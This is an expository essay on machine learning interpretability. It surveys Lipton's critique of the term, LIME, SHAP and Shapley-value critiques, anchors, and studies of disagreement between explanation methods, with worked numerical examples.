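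The workshop paper lists four aims, and the later versions add a fifth, fairness. The most common is trust, which Lipton finds as unclear as interpretability. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. Trust could also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, even if the understanding has no practical use. Or it could mean confidence that the model will achieve the real goal in actual use. A police department might trust a model to forecast crime accurately without trusting it to account for racial bias in the records, or for the effects of sending more officers to the same neighbourhoods.

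In the expanded version, Lipton added another sense of trust, the willingness to hand over control. This depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. People lose nothing by handing over decisions to a model that fails only where they also fail, but they have a reason to keep supervising a model that fails on cases they find easy, even if it is as accurate as they are overall.

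Another aim is to learn about causes. A regression might show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between the drug thalidomide and birth defects. But training rewards a model for finding associations of any kind, including those in which an unrecorded factor causes both things. Lipton therefore expects interpretations to provide hypotheses for scientists to test, not causal conclusions.

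Transferability is a model's ability to keep working when conditions change. The pneumonia model lacked it because using the model would have changed how hospitals treated asthmatics. Lipton also gives the example of FICO, an American credit-scoring company that uses logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the model's features, by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending. If enough people do this, the score may stop predicting who will repay. Interpretability doesn't prevent this, and borrowers who know which features count can manipulate them more easily.

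Sometimes the aim is to inform a person who will make the decision, a goal Lipton calls informativeness. A diagnostic model could show a doctor similar past cases, which may help even if the doctor learns nothing about how the model works.

The remaining aim is fair and ethical decisions. Courts already use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to release, and high accuracy or AUC gives little assurance that the predictions don't discriminate by race. People therefore ask to see the reasons for the predictions. In the expanded 2017 version, Lipton noted that little published work on interpretability considered how someone could contest a decision.

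### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides interpretability methods into two categories, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how a model works, and it can apply to the whole model, its parts or the algorithm that trained it. Post-hoc explanation extracts further information from a trained model without necessarily showing how the model works.

A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton estimates that most people could do this for a linear model with 20 parameters, but few would claim to take in a thousand parameters at once. By this standard, a small neural network can be more transparent than a large linear model. The 2018 version notes that the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction can differ greatly. For example, a person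 could follow a single prediction through 15 yes-or-no tests in a decision tree but could not take in the whole tree, which can have up to 32,768 endpoints.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A branch of a decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a linear weight seems to show how strongly a feature is associated with the outcome. Decomposability requires inputs that people can understand, which excludes many features that specialists construct from raw data. Lipton also warns that even a readable weight depends on the model's other features. For example, the weight for flu vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

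He gives no figures, but an invented population shows how the sign can change:

| | Number vaccinated | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 older people | 800 | 10% | 20% |
| 1,000 younger people | 200 | 1% | 2% |
| All 2,000 people | 1,000 | 8.2% | 5.6% |

Vaccination halves the risk in both age groups. Overall, though, vaccinated people catch flu more often, because most of them are old. A logistic regression with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of about +0.41. Adding age group as a feature changes that weight to about −0.80. Both models fit their data correctly, but someone who saw only the first might conclude that the vaccine causes flu. LIME would not correct this mistake, because it describes the model and not the vaccine. It would faithfully report a positive weight for vaccination in the first model.

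Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, researchers understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data they have not seen. Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee that the training methods for deep networks would work on a new problem. He noted that humans have none of these three kinds of transparency.

In the expanded version, Lipton lists four kinds of post-hoc explanation:

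- Text: one system he describes uses a model to choose actions and another to put the strategy into words. The second model learned to imitate explanations by human players, so its descriptions may sound right without being true of the first model.
- Visualisation: researchers altered an image to increase the activity of selected nodes in an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over it. This was probably because the training photographs included so many animals.
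- Local explanation: a saliency map draws the gradient as a picture, highlighting the pixels that would affect the output most if they changed. The map may look very different after moving a single pixel.
- Example: a program reports which other cases a network represents most similarly, much as a doctor might refer to earlier patients.

All four post-hoc approaches let developers keep an accurate black-box model and explain it afterwards. The expanded version of Lipton's paper discusses LIME under local explanation, alongside saliency maps.

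LIME also involves transparency, but of its surrogate model rather than the black box. The surrogate might be a weighted list of ten words, which a reader can both simulate and examine term by term. Lipton treats Ribeiro and colleagues' notion of an interpretable model, one that is easy to present in words or pictures, as a form of simulatability. But a reader who works through the surrogate's sum follows a calculation that the black box never made, so what they learn about the black box depends entirely on the surrogate's fidelity.

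### What "trust" means in the LIME paper

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. Lipton cites their paper as an example of equating trust with confidence in a model's accuracy. This is only partly fair, because they repeatedly warn that accuracy on held-out data can mislead. Their definition of trusting a model is closer to Lipton's idea of confidence under real conditions.

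However, the rest of the paper uses "trust" in several other ways:

| Part of the LIME paper | What counts as trust | Closest of Lipton's senses |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Users accept the model and its recommendations | Feeling at ease |
| Simulated users judging single predictions | The prediction stays the same without the words marked untrustworthy | None |
| Workers choosing between newsgroup classifiers | Picking the one that is more accurate on new web pages | Confidence under real conditions |
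| Guitar photograph | The mistake looks reasonable to a person | Willingness to hand over control |
| Wolves and huskies | Students say they trust the classifier to work in the real world | Confidence under real conditions, as reported by the students |

A result about one kind of trust may not hold for another. For instance, Ribeiro and colleagues cite evidence that explanations make people accept more film recommendations, but people might accept more even if the recommendations were no better. In the simulated test, a correct prediction can still count as untrustworthy because it depends on a marked word. The test therefore measures which words the classifier relies on, which is useful to know but is not one of the senses of trust on Lipton's list.

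The experiments each have a clear measure, so this criticism doesn't invalidate them. It applies to the general claim that explanations help people decide what to trust, because no single experiment tests that claim and the results measure different things.

### Lipton's conclusions

Lipton first disputes the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. He accepts it for algorithmic transparency, but notes that a linear model with thousands of features is not simulatable. Deep networks can even be more decomposable, because they usually work on raw or lightly processed data whose meaning is clear, while linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well. In his own work on hospital records, linear models came close to the performance of recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, only when they were no longer decomposable. Deep networks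 also learn rich internal representations that researchers can visualise or use to find similar cases. He concedes that linear models have a better record in studying the natural world, but knows of no theoretical reason why this must be so.

Lipton rules out a general ranking of linear models and deep networks by interpretability, but someone choosing between two particular models may still have good reason to call the linear one more interpretable. For example, a linear model with ten readable features has all three kinds of transparency, while a deep network for the same task might have none.

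He also concludes that any claim of interpretability should name a definition. Authors can then show directly that a model is transparent, but if they offer post-hoc explanations, they should state their purpose and provide evidence that the explanations achieve it. Ribeiro and colleagues met this standard in the experiment where workers cleaned the newsgroup classifier, because they wanted a classifier that works on new text and measured how well it did so.

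Lipton's third conclusion is that transparency can conflict with other aims. Doctors may be quicker to trust a model they can follow, but patients could be worse off if a black box would have been more accurate. Lipton asks developers to check that they are giving up accuracy for a good reason and not just because an institution dislikes new methods. The pneumonia researchers had such a reason. The later readable model of Caruana and colleagues showed that a conflict is not inevitable.

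Finally, Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading, and compares them to the reasons colleges give for admissions decisions. Several journalists and social scientists have shown that citing qualities such as leadership or originality often disguises racial or gender discrimination. Developers who optimise a program to satisfy the people who ask for explanations could, even unintentionally, make it produce similarly acceptable but false reasons.

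LIME fits its surrogate to the black box's outputs, not to how plausible people find the explanation. But its users choose the kernel width, the superpixels and the number of features. If they adjust these settings until the explanation looks sensible, they are selecting for plausibility, even though each explanation they tried was the best fit for its settings.

### The texts of 2017 and 2018

A follow-up essay, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017), takes its title from a stock argument for interpretable models, that doctors will reject a neural network's diagnosis unless they know the reasons for it. Lipton objected that few researchers had asked doctors what they would accept. He argued that researchers should find out what the people affected want, whether their demands are reasonable, and whether any method could meet them. For example, no explanation technique could satisfy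 a demand that whoever decides on a loan must understand what a loan is, because a trained classifier has no such understanding.

Lipton added that people often blame neural networks for faults that all supervised learning shares. A linear model can't distinguish essential correlations from accidental ones either. In the flu example, nothing in the one-feature model shows that age is responsible for the positive weight.

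The essay is just as critical of those who dismiss interpretability on the grounds that humans cannot explain their decisions either. Lipton pointed out that everyone at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected that to lead to a trip to California. Such explanations draw on knowledge of how the world works. A linear model is interpretable in that it is simple, but it cannot explain what in the world its predictions depend on. People can usually explain this about their decisions, even though the process by which they reach them is not simple.

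In 2016, Lipton stressed that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. In his 2017 essay, he still accepted that people lie and that their explanations can be incomplete, but he shifted his emphasis and presented human explanation as something valuable that models lack. He based the essay on his impressions of the field and offered no evidence of what doctors want.

The 2018 version of *The Mythos* is much harsher about LIME. Lipton finds it strange that people value LIME for its ability to explain models without gradients, yet mostly use it on models that have them. In those cases, he finds it unclear what LIME provides beyond "a noisy estimate of the gradient". Whether superpixels are more informative than a plain gradient may depend on how one chooses them. He also asks who can decide which settings are correct if nobody has rigorously defined the objective.

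The comparison with the gradient does not fit the standard LIME software well, because LIME's weights average the effects of large changes to the image rather than infinitely small ones. This can be an advantage where the gradient is zero. LIME also works for people who can query a model but can't compute its gradient. Lipton gives no figures to support his claim about how people mostly use LIME.

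His objection about settings is stronger. As the "not bad" example showed, the kernel width can determine whether a word appears to matter, and LIME's formula doesn't specify which width is right.

In the 2018 version, Lipton also complains that work on textual and visual explanations considers their form and appeal but has no rigorous standard of correctness. He notes that researchers sometimes avoid the issue by asking people which explanations they prefer. That practice would reward the plausible but false explanations he warns about.

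In a later interview, Weights & Biases' *Zack Chase Lipton — The Medical Machine Learning Landscape*, Lipton made a similar complaint about the word "generalization", which researchers use both for predicting new cases from the same source and for coping with changed conditions. He also criticised medical studies that estimate how likely patients are to die given a treatment and then present that estimate as the treatment's effect. By then, his research included both changing conditions and causation, two of the five aims for which people want interpretability. Both can be studied directly, without explaining a black box. In 2016, he had similarly proposed that better objectives and performance measures could close some of the gaps.

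### How much damage the ambiguity does

In the same year as the journal version, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, called interpretability a "suitcase word", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs together several meanings. Papers that appear to discuss the same question may therefore be about different concepts. But Lipton and Steinhardt accept that such words are useful in ordinary speech and as names for broad ambitions. For example, "artificial intelligence" may be a good name for a university department, although it would cause confusion as a quantity in an equation.

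This is more moderate than the claim in Lipton's journal version that the different ideas "must be disentangled before any progress can be made". LIME recovered over 90% of the words that the test classifiers used, and that result holds whatever "interpretability" means. But an argument is invalid if it changes the meaning of the word halfway through. Suppose someone argues that short linear models are interpretable because they are simple, that patients deserve interpretable decisions because they deserve to know what caused their illness, and that hospitals should therefore use short linear models. Both premises could be true, but the conclusion does not follow, because a simple model may reveal nothing about causes.

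Lipton's more serious worry, in the expanded version, is that neither algorithms nor experiments can solve a badly formulated problem. The choice of LIME's kernel width shows how this matters in practice. A narrow kernel suits someone who wants to know the effect of deleting a single word, while a wide one suits someone who wants a word's average contribution over all combinations of words. Someone who only wants "an interpretable explanation" has no basis for choosing between them.

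Lipton's own taxonomy, which he presented as a first step, supplies only some of the missing definitions. The clearest is algorithmic transparency, because one can prove whether training converges to a unique solution. But a linear model with a million weights could pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that anyone understands the trained model. Simulatability is also close to testable, since one could give people a model's parameters and time how long they take to work out a prediction, but someone has to decide what counts as a reasonable time. In 2016, Lipton wrote that this ambiguity could span only a couple of orders of magnitude, and in the expanded version of 2017 he changed "a couple" to "several". Even a factor of 100 is larger than the 50-fold difference between 20 parameters, which most people could handle, and a thousand, which few could.

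Decomposability is less precise because it requires each part to have an "intuitive" explanation. The positive weight for flu vaccination has an intuitive explanation, but that explanation leads to the wrong conclusion about the vaccine.

For post-hoc explanations, the taxonomy mostly describes the form of the output, and its categories overlap. The workshop paper lists saliency maps under visualisation, while the expanded version moves them to local explanations. Researchers still use the main division between transparency and post-hoc explanation, as Culcu (2025) does in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*. They can use it to state what kind of explanation they are offering, but not to show that a particular explanation is correct. LIME's closest thing to a standard of correctness is fidelity, which can be measured only after someone has chosen the neighbourhood.

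## Shapley values, anchors and the disagreement between methods, 2017 to 2022

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) tried to spare LIME's users from choosing a kernel width. They listed three properties that the numbers in an explanation should have, proved that only one set of numbers has all three, and found the weighting that makes LIME's regression produce it. They called the method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It soon overtook LIME. Its Python package had over six million downloads in one 30-day period, compared with more than 350,000 for LIME's, according to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023).

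### Deriving the weights from axioms

Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods, including LIME and the sampling procedure of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, all produce explanations of the same form:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here z′ is LIME's list of ones and zeros for the M interpretable parts, φ₀ is a base value, and φᵢ is the credit that part i receives. They asked for three properties:

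- Local accuracy: for the original input, the base value and the credits add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a part that the original input lacks receives no credit.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that adding part i makes at least as large a difference as before, whichever other parts are present, then part i's credit does not fall.

All six methods already satisfied missingness, so the other two properties do most of the work. Building on a 1985 theorem from game theory, Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. If v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in S are present, the Shapley value of part i is

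$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all parts. The bracket is the difference part i makes when added to S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

The two words in the review "not bad" can be added in two orders. The classifier's probability of "positive" was 0.8 with both words present, 0.4 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad" and 0.5 with neither.

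| Order in which the words arrive | Effect of "not" | Effect of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| "bad", then "not" | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0 |

The base value of 0.5 plus the two words' values, 0.3 and 0, equals 0.8, the classifier's output for the full review. LIME with a = 1 gives the words the same weights, but its surrogate predicts 0.6 for the full review, so it violates local accuracy. It satisfies consistency here because each weight is an average of the word's two effects, which cannot fall when both effects rise. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives an example of the opposite failure in Saabas values, an older method for decision trees. These values satisfy local accuracy but violate consistency because they do not average over all orders.

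The formula requires the model's output for every subset of the parts, which is impractical for a long text. Lundberg and Lee's method for arbitrary models, KernelSHAP, instead fits LIME's linear surrogate by least squares, drops the penalty on complexity, and gives a copy with the parts in S this weight:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the full input and for the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. In the example, this fixes φ₀ at 0.5 and makes the two credits sum to 0.3. The two one-word texts have equal weights of 1/2, so the regression only has to minimise

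$$\big(0.4 - 0.5 - \phi_{\text{not}}\big)^2 + \big(0.1 - 0.5 - \phi_{\text{bad}}\big)^2$$

while keeping that sum. The minimum is at φ_not = 0.3 and φ_bad = 0, the Shapley values.

LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the input, but KernelSHAP's do not. For an input with 15 parts, a copy with one part missing and a copy with only one part left each have a weight of 1/15, about 1,700 times the weight of a copy with seven parts left. KernelSHAP is therefore local only in that it explains one prediction, and its explanation covers the whole range from the full input to the empty one.

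Matching the model exactly at both ends also has a price:

| Text | Classifier | LIME's surrogate (a = 1) | KernelSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neither word | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

LIME's surrogate is off by 0.2 on all four texts. KernelSHAP's is exact on two texts and off by 0.4 on the other two, so its total squared error is twice as large. Local accuracy therefore guarantees a correct sum for one input but is little indication of fidelity on other inputs.

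Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as SHAP does. In one story, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either fever or a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and 30 people divided the score of a patient who had both. In another, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and together earned a dollar for each correct answer by the best performer, or $5. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and $3, $2 and nothing for the men. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods. However, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide a total, which favours a method whose values add up to that total. The results also don't show that people need a division of credit to understand a model.

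### What the axioms leave open

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive credits with the three properties. The proof does not show that such credits answer a user's question, and Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that they often do not.

One of their objections concerns additivity, an axiom used in the classical derivation of the Shapley value. It requires that a feature's credit in the sum of two games equal the sum of its credits in each. (*Explainable AI for Trees* uses the same word for local accuracy, a different property.) The axiom suits models that add up separate effects. In a linear model with independent features, feature i receives βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is easy to interpret. But suppose a model multiplies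 independent features that each average zero. The expected product is zero until the last feature is known, so all features share the credit equally. With two features of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each receives 0.5, though one is a hundred times larger than the other. Lundberg and Lee derived the Shapley value without assuming additivity, but their properties lead to the same numbers, so anyone who rejects this result must also give up one of those properties.

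A person also cannot tell from a positive credit how to change a feature to raise their score. Kumar and colleagues consider the score f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² for a feature x with a standard normal distribution. The average score is 0, so a person with x = 1 has a score of 2 and a credit of +2. That person might try to increase x further, although any change would lower the score.

The axioms also take v(S) as given, and someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be missing. Text allows deletion, but a patient's record must contain some age. There are two common ways to fill the gap:

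- Marginal averaging draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones. (Kumar and colleagues call this interventional.)
- Conditional averaging draws them only from cases that match the known features.

If a patient is known only to be 90 years old, marginal averaging can fill in the missing features with a pregnancy, whereas conditional averaging uses values typical of 90-year-olds. The two methods agree if the features are independent. Otherwise, they generally produce different Shapley values for the same model and patient, though both sets satisfy the Shapley axioms. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP estimates them by treating the features as independent, so it actually computes marginal averages.

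Marginal averaging, like TREPAN and LIME, can test the model on impossible cases. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, in which the third is always the product of the first two. Nearly every filled-in case breaks that rule, so the explanation depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any it saw in training. Conditional averaging avoids impossible cases, but it requires a model of how the features relate, which may be harder to build than the classifier. It can also give credit to a feature the classifier ignores, if that feature helps predict one the classifier uses. Some researchers consider this a fault, but others want it because an auditor looking for racial discrimination may need to know that a postcode stands in for race.

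Conditional credits also depend on which features are listed. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a model in which one feature duplicates another. The "not bad" example shows the same effect if its four probabilities are treated as expected outputs given what is known. Adding a flag that is always on when "bad" is present doesn't change the predictions, but counting the flag as a third feature raises the credit for "not" from 0.30 to 0.43 and gives "bad" and the flag −0.07 each. An auditor who lists the flag would conclude that "bad" counts against the review, while one who omits it would conclude that the word makes no difference. Two fairness audits of the same model could likewise reach different results if the two features were a protected characteristic and its perfect proxy.

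The zero for "bad" is a problem even without the flag. Deleting that word lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4 and changes the label to negative. The Shapley value is zero only because the word's two effects cancel. The axioms guarantee zero for a feature that never makes a difference, but other features can receive zero too.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that this can happen even with exact Shapley values, and that an irrelevant feature can receive credit while a relevant one receives none. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can receive larger values than relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. Both papers call a feature relevant if it appears in some rule that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary conditions. That definition is reasonable for someone who wants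 to know what guarantees a prediction, but Shapley values were designed to divide a total. The values also depend on which output is explained. If v is the label (1 for a probability above 0.5 and 0 otherwise), only the full review scores 1, so "not" and "bad" receive 0.5 each.

### Anchors: rules in place of weights

An anchor is a rule that almost always fixes a model's prediction whenever the rule holds. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, proposed looking for such rules in 2016 and published a full method in *Anchors* (2018). They give the example of a reader who sees a LIME explanation with a positive weight for "not" in one sentence and wrongly expects the word to have the same effect in another. That mistake is harder to make with an anchor.

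Two quantities describe a rule A, given a distribution D of altered copies of the input x:

$$\text{prec}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ holds for } z\big), \qquad \text{cov}(A) = P_{z \sim D}\big(A \text{ holds for } z\big)$$

The model f now returns a class. A rule's precision is the share of the copies satisfying it that get the same class as x. Its coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy it. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is, with high probability, at least 0.95.

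In the "not bad" example, suppose that the four texts are equally likely and that a probability above 0.5 counts as positive:

| Words that must be present | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1 |
| "not" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "bad" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 1/4 |

Keeping both words preserves the positive label every time, but keeping only one preserves it in just half the cases, so the anchor is {"not", "bad"}. This anchor shows that the words interact, which weights of 0.3 and 0 do not show.

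A long text has too many possible rules to check every one. The basic search starts with the empty rule, tries adding each condition, keeps the most precise result and repeats until the rule is precise enough. It estimates precision by querying the model and spends most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. At each step it samples from the rule with the best average so far and from the other rule whose true precision could still be highest. This search looks for a short rule and never computes coverage, because short rules usually cover more cases. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the software's default for text also minimises length, since computing coverage takes a lot of computation and requires a collection of texts that may not be available.

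The rules can expose faults quickly. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again, one anchor for "re-arrested" was being male, black and unmarried, with one to five prior offences and a crime not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail. In a system that answers questions about photographs, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the word "What", and the system also replied "dog" when asked what floor the picture featured. Ribeiro and colleagues also report a user study in which people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none.

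Ribeiro and colleagues call anchors faithful by construction, but this holds only for the distribution D. For text, D replaces words with similar words of the same grammatical type, so the sentences stay coherent. For images, it pastes another photograph over everything outside the anchor, which they admit is quite unrealistic. A different D could give the same rule a different precision, or produce a different rule. An anchor also provides no information about inputs it doesn't cover. For example, the rule {"not", "bad"} doesn't indicate how the classifier will treat a review that lacks the word "bad". Ribeiro and colleagues expect predictions near the boundary between two classes to need long rules, which cover few cases.

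### How often the methods disagree

By the early 2020s, a data scientist could explain one prediction with several methods and get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American technology and financial companies. Almost always, 22 of them applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreement. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

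Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations list |
| Rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position with the same sign |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings over a chosen set of features, from −1 to 1 |
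| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order |

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME and KernelSHAP with four methods that use gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the input), Gradient × Input (the gradient times the feature values) and Integrated Gradients (the average gradient along a line from a blank input to the real one, times the feature values). They used the COMPAS records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, 1,000 German loan applications with twenty features each, a large collection of news sentences, and photographs. For the methods that use random samples, they increased the number of samples until the results settled or the number was well above what earlier work recommended, so variation between runs of one method should not account for much of the disagreement.

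For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. The methods agreed more often on which features were in the top five, but COMPAS has only seven features, so any two lists of five share at least three, and two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, which have more features, and tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

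The methods agreed less on news sentences. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, meaning they placed fewer than one word in ten in the same position. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked superpixels or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked superpixels very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients ranked individual pixels with almost no correlation (0.001). The superpixels came from maps that outline objects, so each image probably had few parts to rank, which makes agreement easier.

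Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to find out how people deal with such conflicts. In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't measure how common disagreement is. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time.

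About a third of the reasons participants gave for their choices concerned a method's theory, stability or date of publication, and another third were that one result matched their intuition better. A further 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, often without further argument. One participant preferred Integrated Gradients for its axioms, but axioms cannot settle such a dispute, since even two sets of Shapley values for the same prediction can differ. Lipton warned about choosing the explanation that matches intuition. If a model relies on something absurd, people who choose this way would reject its most accurate explanation.

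Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday work described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That figure covers only the 14 participants who said they had met the problem at work. Seven of them had personal rules, five had no solution, and two used some measure such as fidelity. The sample is small, but the answers are consistent with the reasons participants gave for their choices in the experiment.

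### One function, several neighbourhoods

Explanation methods can disagree even when each is correct. For the linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), the gradient is 3 for the first feature and 1 for the second, so the first looks more important. Setting each feature to zero in turn lowers the output by 3 and 10, so the second looks more important. The results differ because the gradient describes the effect of a small change in a feature, while setting it to zero describes the effect of removing it.

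Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that this kind of difference separates eight popular methods. Each one, they argue, fits a linear model g to the black box f, and the methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in the error they minimise:

| Method | Altered copies of the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random features switched off, weighted by LIME's kernel | Outputs |
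| KernelSHAP | Random features switched off, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Drops in output |
| C-LIME | Random noise added to every feature | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to every feature | Gradients |
| Gradient | The same, with the noise shrinking to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
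| Gradient × Input | The same, with the number close to 1 | Gradients |

Krishna and colleagues had found in the COMPAS data that the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but that methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The table accounts for this pattern, since the first two methods add noise to the input and the other two rescale it.

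Some popular methods for neural networks, such as Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, do not fit this account. LIME fits it only loosely, because its surrogate takes ones and zeros where f may take continuous features. Han and colleagues do not consider this true function approximation. They add that, as far as they know, LIME's implementations do not test the surrogate on copies held back from the fit, so the surrogate could match a small sample of copies well and others badly.

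Their main theoretical result is a "no free lunch" theorem, named after similar results in learning theory. Let 𝒢 be the family of simple models, such as linear ones, and let ℓ(f, g, x) be the error of g at input x. The distance from f to the family is the smallest worst-case error that any member can achieve:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x)$$

The theorem states that however well an explanation g* fits f in one neighbourhood of x₀, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, 𝒢). The proof builds that neighbourhood:

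1. Find the input x_adv at which g* has its largest error.
2. Take the points on the straight line from x₀ to x_adv as the new neighbourhood.
3. The largest error of g* there is its error at x_adv, which is its worst error anywhere.
4. No member of the family has a worst error below d(f, 𝒢), so neither does g*.

The "not bad" example illustrates the theorem. The effect of "not" is 0.8 higher when "bad" is present than when it is missing. No pair of weights can express this, so every linear surrogate is off by at least 0.2 on at least one of the four texts. LIME with a = 1 is off by 0.2 on all four, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. A surrogate that is exact for the full review and both single deletions predicts −0.3 for the empty text, but the true value is 0.5.

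The theorem is easy to prove and makes few assumptions, but it has limited practical use. The line to x_adv may extend far beyond what a user would call local, and an explanation that fails there could still be good near the input. The theorem does rule out a method that is best for every neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues also ran an experiment with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They altered the features that each method rated least important and measured how little the prediction changed. When they set the features to zero, methods that switch features off or rescale the input did best. When they added noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The choice of perturbation can thus determine in advance which method does best on a benchmark, including when a developer uses the benchmark to settle a disagreement between methods.

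### Choosing a method

Han and colleagues propose choosing an explanation method that recovers the black box exactly when the black box is as simple as the surrogate. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test with a linear model because they return its coefficients. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients fail because they return the coefficients multiplied by the feature values. For features that are either present or absent, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. They found no existing method suitable for features with several discrete values.

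This rule helps catch methods that fail even in easy cases. A model built from sine waves is a harder case for on-off methods, because if the wave is at zero for the feature's actual value, switching the feature off changes nothing and the method misses the wave. But under the rule, the coefficients are the right answer, whereas a borrower who asks how much a debt of $10,000 contributed to a score wants the coefficient times the debt. The rule also concerns cases where f is simple, while people mostly explain complex models. Within each group of suitable methods, Han and colleagues leave the choice of neighbourhood to the user.

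Another approach is to change the model so that the choice of explanation method matters less. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained neural networks with an extra penalty whenever the gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed. On Californian housing data, pairwise rank agreement rose from 87% to 96% between those two methods, and from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in the training. On another data set, agreement improved with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy. The training probably makes the model closer to linear, and for a linear model the neighbourhood matters much less. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable, and the approach does not help someone who has to explain an existing model.

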